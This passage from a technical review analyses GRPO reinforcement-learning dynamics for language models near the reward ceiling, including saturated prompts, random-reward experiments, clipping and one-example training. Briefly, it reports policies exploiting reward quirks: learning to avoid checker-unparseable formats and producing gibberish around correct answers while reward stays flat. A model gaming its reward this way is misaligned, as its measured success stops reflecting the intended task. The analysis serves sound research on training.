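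Adam also amplifies small gradients. In the two-choice problem with exact gradients, dividing by the recent gradient size makes every step about equally long. The log-odds then grow in proportion to the number of steps, so going from 4.6 to 9.2 takes no longer than going from 0 to 4.6. Under plain gradient flow, the second increase takes about a hundred times as long as the first. Sampling weakens the effect. If a parameter receives a gradient of fixed size on 1% of steps and zero otherwise, its root-mean-square gradient is a tenth of that size. Adam therefore moves it on average at about 10% of the speed it would have if the gradient arrived on every step, compared with 1% for plain gradient steps. This applies only when nearly the whole batch is close to the ceiling. Otherwise the prompts with large gradients dominate, as in the experiments of Razin, Zhou and colleagues.

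Amplifying rare failures also amplifies mistakes in the reward. Suppose an automatic checker rejects one correct answer in a thousand because it cannot parse the format. At a success rate of 90%, this hardly matters. Once the policy's true failure rate has fallen to one in a thousand, about half of the recorded failures are correct answers, and each one that is the only failure in its group gets an advantage of −2.65. The policy then learns to avoid formats the checker cannot parse. This is harmless here, but it illustrates how optimization pressure near the reward ceiling can act on quirks of the reward that had almost no influence earlier in training. This probably matters more for edge instantiation than the size of the updates does.

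### Filtering changes what the curve measures

*DAPO* replaces tied groups with newly drawn prompts, a step called dynamic sampling. Yu and colleagues added this technique to their 32-billion-parameter model last, and the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 42 to 50.

Filtering also makes the training curve much less informative if the curve averages only over the groups the filter keeps. The following figures assume groups of eight and the same success rate on every prompt.

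| Success rate | Mixed groups among 128 prompts | Prompts drawn per mixed group | Average reward over mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 73 | 1.8 | 0.824 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 13 | 0.871 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 125 | 0.875 |

The failure rate falls a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, while the filtered average rises by five points and then stops at its maximum of seven eighths (0.875). The number of prompts drawn per mixed group is far more informative than this average, because it keeps rising as long as failures keep getting rarer. Someone who plotted only the average might conclude from the plateau that the policy was stuck.

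Filtering also keeps the updates large because every batch is full of mixed groups. In the two-choice problem, the log-odds therefore rise by a roughly constant amount per update, and the failure rate falls exponentially. The failure rate still follows the $1/t$ law when measured against the number of rollouts, because the policy has to generate more and more responses to find each failure. Whether pressure seems to fade therefore depends partly on whether training is plotted against updates or rollouts.

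Finding failures takes noticeably more time well before reward nears its maximum. In *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured 192 seconds of rollout generation per training step with DAPO and 104 with GRPO. Yu and colleagues argue that the extra sampling need not slow training, since a few very long responses take up most of the generation time, and their run with filtering reached the same performance sooner. That argument is weaker when a batch needs 125 times as many prompts.

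Zhao and colleagues avoid this computation by training a small model to predict the success rate on each prompt before the policy generates anything. They keep only prompts with a prediction between 0.2 and 0.8. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the average over five benchmarks from 37.9 to 39.4 with about the same amount of computation as GRPO. But at a success rate of 0.9, more than half of the groups would have contained both successes and failures. If the predictions are accurate, a filter like this removes direct reward pressure on a prompt long before the policy has stopped failing on it. Further improvement on that prompt can then come only from training on other prompts.

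### Training on prompts the model already solves

The most direct way to test what a model can still learn from saturated prompts is to train it only on them. For *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues selected about 4,300 problems from a standard mathematics dataset, all of which the base model had solved in eight out of eight sampled attempts. They ran ordinary GRPO on these problems for two epochs, again sampling eight attempts per problem, and evaluated the models on eight benchmarks.

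| Model and benchmark | Base model | After plain GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, average of eight | 28.15 | 28.93 |
| Qwen3-4B, average of eight | 35.76 | 38.74 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 19.58 | 31.98 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 13.13 | 27.40 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA (graduate-level science) | 38.89 | 31.31 |

Yang and colleagues call these gains modest, which is fair for the averages, but the 4-billion-parameter model showed larger changes on single benchmarks. It more than doubled its score on AIME 2025 after training on problems that it could apparently already solve. It also answered 15 fewer of the 198 GPQA questions correctly, though with one attempt per question some of that loss may be noise. The smaller model's AIME 2025 score rose only from 9.06 to 9.17. Yang and colleagues repeated only the smaller model's training with other seeds, and its average over three runs was 29.38 with a standard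 deviation of 0.41. The smaller model's gain therefore looks real but small, while the large changes in the 4-billion-parameter model come from a single run.

Many of the problems that seemed to give no reward signal probably did give one, because a policy that solves a problem in all eight screening attempts can still fail on it later. A problem with a true success rate of 0.9 passes an eight-attempt screen 43% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.95 passes 66% of the time. Two epochs over 4,300 problems produce 8,600 new groups. If the true success rate were 99% on every problem, about 660 of those groups would contain a failure, and even at 99.9% about 70 would. The KL penalty in the training objective is a poor explanation for an improvement over the base model, because it pulls the policy back toward that model.

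A response can fail because of faulty reasoning, but also because it runs past the length limit or puts its answer in the wrong format. A policy that learns to avoid these last two failures will score better on many tests. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which a model kept improving after it had saturated its single training example, and attributes most of the reported gains to format correction. Format correction may also explain some of the gains here. Either way, the reward was still changing the policy, but the jump on AIME 2025 is weaker evidence of better mathematics than it looks.

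Yang and colleagues also tried to restore the missing signal. Their most successful method replaces two of the eight rollouts with deliberate failures, generated by instructing the current policy to solve the problem like a student with a subtle misconception and get the answer wrong. With six successes and two failures, each success gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failure −1.73. The benchmark average was 31.53 for the smaller model and 41.22 for the larger one, compared with 28.93 and 38.74 for plain GRPO. For the smaller model, the method beat plain GRPO in all three seeds, averaging 32.04 against 29.38.

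The content of the failures strongly affected the results. When Yang and colleagues changed only the final answer in correct solutions, the averages fell to 27.70 and 33.38, below both plain GRPO and the untrained models. This is unsurprising, because the update then pushes the policy away from sound reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. When they had the model continue a partial solution toward a predetermined wrong answer, the averages were 30.29 and 37.31, which beat plain GRPO only on the smaller model.

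The deliberate failures also help when only part of the data is saturated. With 40% of the problems saturated, the average rose from 37.97 to 39.78. These experiments show that saturated prompts can still be useful when the training procedure changes, but they do not measure how much optimization pressure remains under the original procedure, because the policy might never make those particular mistakes unless asked to.

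*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes a method that starts new rollouts from the beginnings of the model's own failed solutions, where the model is more likely to go wrong. If it recovers half the time from such a start, more than 99% of groups of eight rollouts contain both successes and failures. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model improved consistently with this training, although it also became somewhat more likely to abandon a correct early line of reasoning. According to the paper, informative failures on saturated problems still exist but are hard to reach by ordinary sampling, which fits the arithmetic above.

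### Does a shortage of mixed groups predict stagnation?

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, tested whether the share of tied groups, which they call the advantage collapse rate, predicts a run's outcome. They trained models in 245 configurations, covering five model sizes, seven levels of problem difficulty and seven group sizes. The collapse rate over the first 100 steps correlated with final accuracy on a mathematics benchmark at $r = -0.785$, accounting for 62% of the variance. In the fitted line, each increase of ten percentage points in the collapse rate corresponds to a drop of about three points in final accuracy.

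The correlation helps spot bad configurations early, but it is weaker evidence about cause. Larger models tend to have fewer tied groups and higher scores, so part of the relationship may reflect model size. The correlation is also little help in understanding the ceiling. In one of He and colleagues' GRPO runs, 24.8% of groups were all wrong and 15.2% all right, so most of the tied groups came from problems that were too hard. A policy with many all-wrong groups still needs to learn from the prompts that give it no signal, whereas a policy with many all-right groups may have little left to learn from those prompts.

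Their intervention experiments are more informative about cause. He and colleagues add invented reward values to a tied group when computing its mean and standard deviation, which gives the real rollouts nonzero advantages. Over five seeds with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 63.2% when they treated only the all-wrong groups, to 60.8% with only the all-right groups, and to 67.2% with both. However, their GRPO baseline behaves strangely. Plain GRPO lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a test of grade-school mathematics from 86.3% to 65.3%, so the intervention may partly be compensating for a poor training setup.

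The gain from all-right groups is also in tension with the results of Yang and colleagues, who tried nearly the same thing. They padded saturated groups with imaginary zero rewards, which gave every correct rollout an equal positive advantage. On the 4-billion-parameter model, all five versions did worse than plain GRPO, with averages between 32.36 and 36.60. On the smaller model, padding with three zeros raised the average to 30.70.

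He and colleagues prove a result that suggests why this kind of signal is unreliable. If every rollout in an all-correct group gets the same positive advantage, the *expected* update points along the gradient of $\log p$, so on average it makes success more likely. When success is nearly certain, that gradient is tiny but the score functions of the individual responses are not, so the update is mostly noise that reinforces whichever correct answers the policy happened to sample. In their runs, groups with both correct and incorrect responses also supplied a real contrast. A training set of only saturated problems provides much less of that contrast to offset the noise.

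As training succeeds, collapsed groups increasingly have rewards near the maximum. *DAPO* showed the share of all-correct prompts growing, and *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) finds the same in agents that operate phone apps. Before training, the groups' average rewards varied widely. Afterwards, groups with almost no reward variation were common, and the densest cluster of groups had an average reward close to 1. A high collapse rate late in such a run means that reward-driven updates are rare, but not necessarily small. If only one group in a batch of 128 contains a failure, that failure alone determines the direction of the reward gradient, and Adam may enlarge the step.

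## What moves a policy when rewards are equal: other training terms and random drift

If every group in a batch is tied, the reward part of a GRPO update is exactly zero. In the simplest case, the policy then stays where it is. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) ran GRPO with no KL penalty or entropy bonus and gave every response a reward of 0, and the model's accuracy did not change. Most training recipes have other components that can move the policy independently of reward.

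### Which way each term pushes

After a long run, the *KL penalty* pulls the policy back toward the reference model, undoing some of what the policy learned from the reward. The penalty's gradient is zero when the policy matches the reference model, so it can only reverse changes that something else caused. The penalty's coefficient is often tiny, such as 0.001, which makes it negligible next to a nonzero reward gradient. But if the penalty supplies the whole gradient for many steps, Adam's rescaling largely cancels the coefficient.

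An *entropy bonus* pushes toward an even spread over all possible tokens, nonsensical ones included. (In experiments with a single training example, an entropy term on its own has even raised accuracy on other problems.)

*Weight decay* shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. In the two-response example, it pulls the log-odds toward zero, which means an even split. In a large network, nobody can predict which behavior this favors, but the effect is small. With a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and a decay coefficient of 0.01, a thousand steps shrink the parameters by about five parts in a million. When a recipe freezes the original network and trains only small added matrices, decay on those matrices pulls the model back toward its starting point, much as a KL penalty does.

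*Momentum* keeps the optimizer moving in the direction of earlier gradients. With the usual coefficient of 0.9, a policy that has been moving steadily covers roughly nine more steps' worth of distance after its gradient becomes zero. Earlier rewards caused this movement, and it matters only to someone examining the first few dozen steps afterward.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) comes close to isolating the effect of the KL penalty. The researchers sampled 512 responses per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. They kept 190 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, on which the model got either all 512 right or all 512 wrong. They then trained on these problems with GRPO, for which their standard settings are groups of eight and a KL coefficient of 0.001. The advantage signal vanished and the KL term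 dominated the update. The paper concludes that such problems do little to improve the policy and mainly keep it near the reference model.

The conclusion is very plausible, but the paper's plot of the average advantage adds little support, because GRPO's advantages average to zero within mixed groups too. (An average over tokens can differ from zero, since it gives long responses more weight.) The share of mixed groups would have been more informative.

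Training usually starts from the reference model, in which case something else must also move the policy before the KL term can pull it back. Rare mixed groups are a good candidate. A screen of 512 attempts is far stricter than the eight attempts that Yang and colleagues used for their saturated problems. A problem with a true success rate of 99% passes it only 0.6% of the time, but one with a rate of 99.9% still passes 60% of the time. If every problem had a 99.9% success rate, a batch of 128 prompts would contain about one mixed group per step. Repeating the run with the KL coefficient at zero would show how much of the movement comes from such groups.

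### Drift between two equally good answers

Equal rewards can also move a policy when the algorithm's baseline is wrong. Suppose responses A and B both earn 1, and the policy picks A with probability $p$. REINFORCE without a baseline reinforces whatever it samples. With learning rate $\eta$, sampling A raises the log-odds of A by $\eta(1-p)$, and sampling B lowers them by $\eta p$. The average change is

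$$p \cdot \eta(1-p) \;-\; (1-p)\cdot \eta p \;=\; 0,$$

but each single change has variance $\eta^2 p(1-p)$. The log-odds therefore follow a random walk. Starting from an even split with $\eta = 0.1$ and one sampled response per update, they typically end up about 1.5 away from zero after 1,000 updates, which is a split of roughly 80 to 20. Which response is ahead is a matter of luck.

The random walk also slows down near the extremes. A policy that picks A 99% of the time will usually sample A again, which barely changes the policy. Over a long run, it therefore spends most of its time with one response much more likely than the other, and loses variety even though both responses earn the same reward.

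The expected change in entropy per update has the opposite sign to

$$\Phi(p) = 1 + (1-2p)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

*Exploration vs Exploitation* derives this function for GRPO with random rewards and no clipping. On average, entropy falls when $p$ is between 0.176 and 0.824 and rises outside that range. Random rewards can therefore raise or lower entropy, depending on how lopsided the policy already is, so a falling entropy curve does not by itself show that training is pushing the policy in a consistent direction.

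If every reward is 1, a baseline of exactly 1 makes every advantage zero and stops the random drift. A baseline of 0.9 makes each step a tenth as long as it would be with no baseline, so the policy needs a hundred times as many updates to drift as far. When all rollouts in a group receive the same reward, GRPO's group mean equals that reward exactly. So does the leave-one-out baseline, which is the average reward of the other rollouts in the group. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula. This kind of drift is therefore mostly a problem for algorithms whose baseline is a learned prediction or an average over different prompts.

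The reward gradient can also shift a policy among equally good answers, without any random drift. Suppose A and B each earn 1, a third response C earns 0, and the policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With one logit per response, the exact reward gradient for each is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, which is $+0.06$ for A, $+0.03$ for B and $-0.09$ for C. The update makes C less likely and widens A's lead over B. Since this involves no sampling noise, every run from this starting point will favor A. The effect fades as C's probability approaches zero.

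### Policy churn

Older reinforcement learning systems show how much a policy can change while its performance stays constant. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that play Atari video games. These agents estimate the value of each possible action and take the one with the highest estimate, known as the greedy action. In a typical run, a single gradient update changed the greedy action in about 10% of all states. The median guess among more than 50 practitioners was that such a change would take 1,000 updates.

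Late in training, when performance had stopped changing, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states. This happened even in Pong, where the policy was arguably optimal by then. Schaul and colleagues explain this with what they call the null space of a policy, meaning all the policies that perform equally well. In many Atari states, the choice of action has no effect or several routes lead to the same result, so the policy can change a lot without losing points.

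To find the cause of the churn, the researchers continued training partly trained agents under altered conditions. Churn stayed high whether they fixed the distribution of training data or replaced the agent's shifting value estimates with observed returns. It fell sharply only when they replaced the deep network with a linear function. They attribute the churn to noisy updates, which change a deep network's outputs in all states, including those that were not in the batch.

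These percentages do not carry over to language models, because a greedy agent switches completely to another action when two nearly equal values change order, whereas a language model's probabilities would shift only a little. Ten million updates at 10% each add up to a million switches per state. But the agent has at most 18 actions, so most of those switches must undo earlier ones, and the net change is small.

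*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) extended the idea to methods that adjust a policy directly. Tang and Berseth define churn as the average change in a network's outputs on inputs outside the training batch. Churn in the value estimates distorts the next policy update, and churn in the policy distorts the next value estimate, so the errors can build on each other. They added a penalty for changing outputs on a second batch, which improved learning in a range of tasks. This result is in slight tension with the earlier paper by Schaul and colleagues, which found that churn helps agents explore and that removing it can hurt. Both can be right if agents produce far more churn than exploration requires, and Schaul and colleagues found signs of that.

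### Training on coin flips

The most striking changes under a flat reward come from experiments with random rewards. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with GRPO and used a simulated coin flip to give each response a reward of 1 or 0. They sampled 16 responses to each of 64 prompts per step and again used neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus. The expected reward is one half at every step whatever the model does, so the reward curve is flat.

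After 300 steps of training with random rewards, accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, had risen by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Training with correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Rewarding only answers that matched a known *wrong* label raised it by 24.1, and rewarding any response with its answer in a box raised it by 13.8. Accuracy also rose when each response had a 70% or 30% chance of being rewarded. It rose even when the chance was one in a thousand, or about one rewarded response per step, though only after a period of random drift.

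Much of the gain seems to come from a habit the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code. It got 61% of those problems right and 28% of the others. Coin-flip training raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy in each group had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points. That estimate is rough because the problems in the two groups differ, but a prompt that made the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

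Llama and OLMo2 models, which lacked a useful habit to amplify, mostly gained nothing from random rewards or got worse. One OLMo2 variant wrote code in 98% of its responses but solved only 21% of problems that way, against 40% in plain language, so writing more code was unlikely to help. Even for the Qwen model, the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the model's release. This matters for edge instantiation because the random rewards seem to have strengthened something the Qwen model already did most of the time, and did not lead it to a new and extreme strategy.

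### The clipping explanation

A random reward doesn't push the policy in a consistent direction, so a consistent gain must come from another source. Shao and colleagues point to *clipping*. GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, eight in their setup. For each token, it computes the ratio $\rho$ of the token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. If the advantage is positive and $\rho$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2, the token stops contributing to the gradient. The same happens if the advantage is negative and $\rho$ drops below $1-\epsilon$.

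With random rewards, positive and negative advantages cancel on average as long as no token hits a limit. Above the upper limit, only the negative advantages still count, and below the lower limit only the positive ones do. The expected gradient therefore becomes

$$\mu\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\rho\,\mathbf{1}(\rho < 1-\epsilon)\;-\;\nabla\rho\,\mathbf{1}(\rho > 1+\epsilon)\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the positive part of the advantage. It pushes tokens back inside the limits.

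Taken literally, clipping pulls the policy back toward where it was a few updates ago. It favors common behavior because its upper limit, 1.2 times a token's old probability, affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token with probability 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the limit, which is impossible, so the limit never restricts its increase. A token with probability 0.02 hits the limit at 0.024. Over many steps, this difference concentrates the policy on what it already tends to do.

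Petrenko and colleagues show that the choice of limits can reverse this effect. *DAPO* uses a wider upper limit (0.28) than lower limit (0.2), which lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise further and tends to preserve entropy. Rounding has the opposite effect. Common software stores log-probabilities in a 16-bit format, and because the exponential function curves upward, symmetric rounding errors in the logarithm make the ratio too large on average. Tokens then reach the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late, which lowers entropy. In a tied group the advantage is zero, so neither clipping, rounding, nor the way the loss averages over tokens can move the policy through that group, though the averaging can affect response length in mixed groups.

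To test the clipping explanation, Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways. None produced a reliable gain over 650 steps, and code use did not rise as it did with clipping. But two of the methods allow only one update per batch of rollouts, so those runs made an eighth as many updates. The third method, deleting the clipping from the code, avoids this problem, but its results varied widely between seeds, with accuracy reaching a high level in some runs and falling in others. The first version of the paper left the mechanism partly open, while the abstract of the February 2026 revision names clipping as the explanation.

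### Disputes and replications

*Exploration vs Exploitation* repeated the experiment with nearly the same settings and got different results. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve either way. The ratio hit its limits on no more than 0.2% of tokens. The paper calculates that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concludes that the correction is too small to be a useful signal.

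That size comparison can't rule out the clipping explanation. Under random rewards the larger part is noise, which accumulates like the square root of the number of updates, while a push that always pointed the same way would accumulate in proportion to that number. A push 17 times smaller would therefore match the noise after $17^2$, or about 290, updates, and 300 steps of eight updates are 2,400. Real corrections won't all point the same way, so this doesn't show that the clipping explanation is right. The runs that improved without clipping are much better evidence against it.

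The paper's own explanation is that wrong rewards harm stronger models less. In a group of $G$ responses with $n$ correct, true rewards give the correct ones a combined push of $n(G-n)/G$ before normalization. Random rewards give them zero on average, and the paper calls the difference damage. The damage shrinks as $n$ approaches $G$, so random rewards do less damage to a strong model, but an average push of zero doesn't explain why the model would improve.

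The experiments are more useful than this model. A Llama model distilled from a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% accuracy within 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clipping, so the gains aren't limited to Qwen models. Its accuracy then collapsed when its gradients exploded around step 150. When trained on harder problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated in accuracy over 20 passes through the data without meaningful improvement.

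A third explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated calculation problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards, but with random rewards it stayed near its starting level or made small, unstable gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, reports that the model could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The review considers the question open, partly because the studies differ in prompts, clipping settings and models. Prompts alone could explain a good deal, since Shao and colleagues found that even irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could raise the Qwen model's initial accuracy considerably. Oertell and colleagues, as cited in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, attribute the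 reported gains to quirks of the algorithms and evaluations, and found that random rewards sometimes made models worse.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared OLMo-2-7B at the end of its main pretraining with the same model after another 5 billion tokens of more selected text. They stored rollouts from each version, assigned random rewards, and trained both versions on the same rollouts and rewards. They ran each combination of trained version and rollout source 16 times, for 500 updates per run. They tested the models on newly generated arithmetic word problems, so memorized answers can't explain the results.

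| Source of rollouts | Model trained | Accuracy at start | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version changed more even with identical data, so the response depends on the model as well as the quality of the rollouts. In the second row, the 16 runs gained an average of 4.5 points, or 72 in total, but the best run alone gained 66.5. The other 15 averaged about 0.4 points, so this looks like drift with one very lucky run. In the last row, the average gain without the best run is still almost 12 points, which is better evidence that runs generally tend to improve.

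In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, every measurement stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They interpret such gains as a sign that the model has abilities it doesn't yet use, and they stress that random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. That is true of each run, but picking the best of 32 by test accuracy introduces some of that information. The best of 32 also rises when the runs spread out more, even if their average stays the same.

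I think these studies observed at least two different effects. In Shao and colleagues' setup, the Qwen runs with clipping improved fairly consistently, which suggests that something other than reward was pushing the policy in a particular direction. Their runs without clipping, and the second row of the table, look much more like random drift.

### Telling directed change from drift

When further training still changes a checkpoint on a reward plateau, three comparisons help identify the cause. The table gives the expected pattern for each kind of change.

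| Kind of change | Runs with different seeds | Distance from the checkpoint after $t$ steps | After shuffling the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed by reward | Usually move the same way | Up to $t$, much slower near the ceiling | Disappears |
| Directed by other terms | Move the same way | Like $t$ at first, then levels off | Mostly remains |
| Drift | Move in unrelated directions | Like $\sqrt{t}$ | Remains |

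We can compare seeds by starting several runs from the same checkpoint and recording each run's movement as a vector $d_i$ of changes in parameters or measured behavior. If each vector is a shared part $m$ plus independent noise, the inner product of two different runs averages $\|m\|^2$, because the noise cancels. A large network has so many parameters that unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so even a small consistent overlap is evidence of a shared part.

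A KL penalty or clipping also produces a shared direction across runs, and seeing the prompts in the same order can too, so a shared direction doesn't have to come from reward. Reward can also drive movements that look unrelated. If there are two equally good ways to raise the reward, different seeds may settle on different ones.

Comparing accuracy can be especially misleading because a model that starts at 2.5% can lose at most 2.5 points but can gain many more, so drift with no preferred direction can produce a positive average gain. This may account for some of the smaller averages that Mao and colleagues report. Their comparison and the repeated runs of Shao and colleagues are the closest published examples of this test, but both compare accuracy, not the direction of movement.

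Measuring how a policy's distance from its starting point grows can help distinguish a constant push from random drift. Four times as many steps should take the policy four times as far under a constant push, but only twice as far under drift. When both are present, drift dominates early and the push dominates later, so a weak push may not be detectable in a short run.

Near the reward ceiling, this test can fail badly. In the two-response example, the log-odds under reward pressure only double between $t = 100$ and $t = 10{,}000$, whereas drift of constant strength would carry a policy ten times as far. Reward pressure can therefore look slower than drift. Other distortions are easier to handle: a falling learning rate slows every kind of movement, momentum makes drift look directed over the first ten steps or so, and a KL penalty eventually stops both drift and reward-driven movement. Apparently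 nobody has published such a growth curve for a language model on a reward plateau.

The most direct way to test whether the reward affects the policy is to continue training from one checkpoint in two branches, one with the true rewards and one with the rewards shuffled among the rollouts of each prompt. Shuffling preserves the number of successes in each group, and therefore the sizes of the advantages, but breaks their connection to the responses. The difference between the two branches, each averaged over several seeds, estimates the effect of the reward. A third branch with every advantage set to zero shows what the KL penalty, entropy bonus and weight decay do by themselves.

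On a plateau near the ceiling, coin-flip rewards are a poor substitute for shuffled rewards. Few groups there contain both successes and failures, but coin flips would make 99% of groups of eight mixed, so the comparison run would receive far more noise than ordinary training does. Early differences between the branches are easier to interpret than late ones, because the branches drift apart as they generate their own rollouts. But a short fork may show no difference because failures are rare near the ceiling and few mixed groups occurred.

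Shao and colleagues ran something close to a fork, starting from a model that had not yet been trained with RL. Scores rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards and 21.4 with random ones, so only 7.7 points depended on knowing which answers were right, if the two effects add up. Someone who compared only the trained model with the original would have attributed all 29.1 points to the reward. Schaul and colleagues forked trained Atari agents to find the causes of churn, but they varied the data, the targets and the network, not the reward. Forking a language model that has already reached its plateau, and shuffling the rewards in one branch, would test much more directly whether the reward is still moving the policy. This would require compute for several extra runs but no new methods.

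## Held-out performance after training accuracy reaches its ceiling

Changes in a model while its training reward is flat matter mainly through their effect on tasks outside the training set. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller relative of the model in the coin-flip experiments, on a single mathematics problem. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight responses per copy, or 1,024 rollouts per step. They ran GRPO for up to 2,000 steps with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, each with a coefficient of 0.001.

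One of the problems is to find a wind speed from the pressure on a sail. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the dataset lists 12.8 as the answer. The untrained model usually worked correctly up to the cube root. In 128 attempts, it answered 12.7 in 57.8% of cases and 12.8 in 6.3%. Much of what the model learned from the reward on this problem therefore appears to have been a rounding error. A second series of runs used a geometry problem.

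### Gains after the ceiling

Training accuracy on both problems leveled off near 100% before step 100, but the average score on six mathematics benchmarks, including MATH-500 and two years of AIME, rose afterward. With the sail problem, the average rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540, to 35.0. With the geometry problem, it rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, to 35.7. The untrained model averaged 17.6, and a model trained on 1,209 problems averaged 35.9. Wang and colleagues call the late improvement post-saturation generalization.

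Checkpoint selection makes the late gains look somewhat larger than they were. Checkpoints were saved every 20 steps, and those reported, at steps 1,540 and 2,000, were chosen for their best average on the same six benchmarks. If measurement noise has a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 70 equally good checkpoints will look about 1.2 points better than it is. The scores can also be sensitive to tiny numerical changes. The untrained model averaged 17.6 in its published 16-bit format and 19.6 after the training software had saved it in 32-bit format. All the trained checkpoints went through the same software, so this difference doesn't bias their comparison, but it makes a gain of 3.4 points less impressive.

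A gain of 9.9 points is too large to be a selection effect. But the geometry run was at only 25.8 at step 500 (calculated by subtraction), while the sail run had already reached 31.6 at step 100. A good part of the larger gain therefore only brought the geometry run up to the level the sail run had reached earlier.

### Gibberish around a correct solution

After about 1,400 steps on the sail problem, or 1.4 million rollouts, the policy's responses to that problem became incoherent. By step 1,860 they consisted of unrelated words and code fragments in several languages, with the correct calculation mixed in. The same happened with the geometry problem after about 1,800 steps. Responses to test problems stayed readable, and accuracy on MATH-500 was 74% at step 1,860. On one cubic equation, the policy tried a sensible method it had not used at step 1,300.

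This looks like a small case of Russell's observation that optimization can push unconstrained variables to extremes. The reward depended only on the final answer, and the rest of the response turned into gibberish while the reward curve stayed flat. The entropy bonus probably caused this, since entropy rose at about the same time. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the reward keeps the answer to the learned problem correct while the policy tries more varied responses. If so, the gibberish came from optimizing the reward and the bonus together, and optimizing the reward alone might never have produced it.

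The policy's answers to held-out problems looked normal, so someone who tested it only on those problems would have missed the gibberish.

### The total gain and the late gain have different causes

Wang and colleagues trained on the sail problem with different parts of the objective switched off. The table gives the best checkpoint for each benchmark.

| Terms in the objective | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
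|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| KL penalty and weight decay | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Entropy bonus | 63.4 | 8.8 |
| Reward | 71.8 | 15.4 |
| Reward, KL penalty and weight decay | 70.8 | 15.0 |
| Reward and entropy bonus | 75.6 | 17.1 |
| All four | 74.8 | 17.5 |

The reward term alone raises MATH-500 accuracy from 36.0% to 71.8%, which is 35.8 of the 39.6 points gained with both terms. The entropy bonus alone raises accuracy by 27.4 points, to 63.4%, after 20 steps, but with longer training the output becomes random and accuracy falls to zero. If the two gains were independent, training with both terms would add more than 63 points, so the terms must produce much of the same improvement.

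The gain after saturation depends much more on the entropy bonus. Without it, the six-benchmark average improved little after about step 150. Adding the bonus raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling the training rollouts at a higher temperature, which makes them more varied, added another 0.8. Wang and colleagues conclude that the reward term is the main contributor to the improvement from one-example training, which is correct for the total improvement but not for the part that comes after saturation.

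The bonus could produce the late gain in two ways. Wang and colleagues propose that it causes occasional errors, which keep training accuracy slightly below 100% and allow the reward to keep changing the policy, as with the rare failures discussed earlier. They support this by showing that the reward term's gradient remained nonzero after step 100. Alternatively, the bonus might improve the policy directly, while the reward only keeps it from producing random text. Removing the bonus would eliminate the late gain in either case, so the ablation cannot distinguish between these explanations. Keeping the bonus and shuffling the rewards from step 100 onward would distinguish them better.

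Held-out performance depended on which answer earned the reward. With 12.7, which is more accurate than 12.8, MATH-500 accuracy was 73.4%, about the same as with 12.8. With 4, which the untrained model occasionally gave, it was only 57.0%. With a large number that the model never guessed, it was 64.4%, close to the result for the entropy bonus alone. Training accuracy plateaued at the same ceiling with 4 as with 12.8, but held-out accuracy ended almost 18 points lower with 4.

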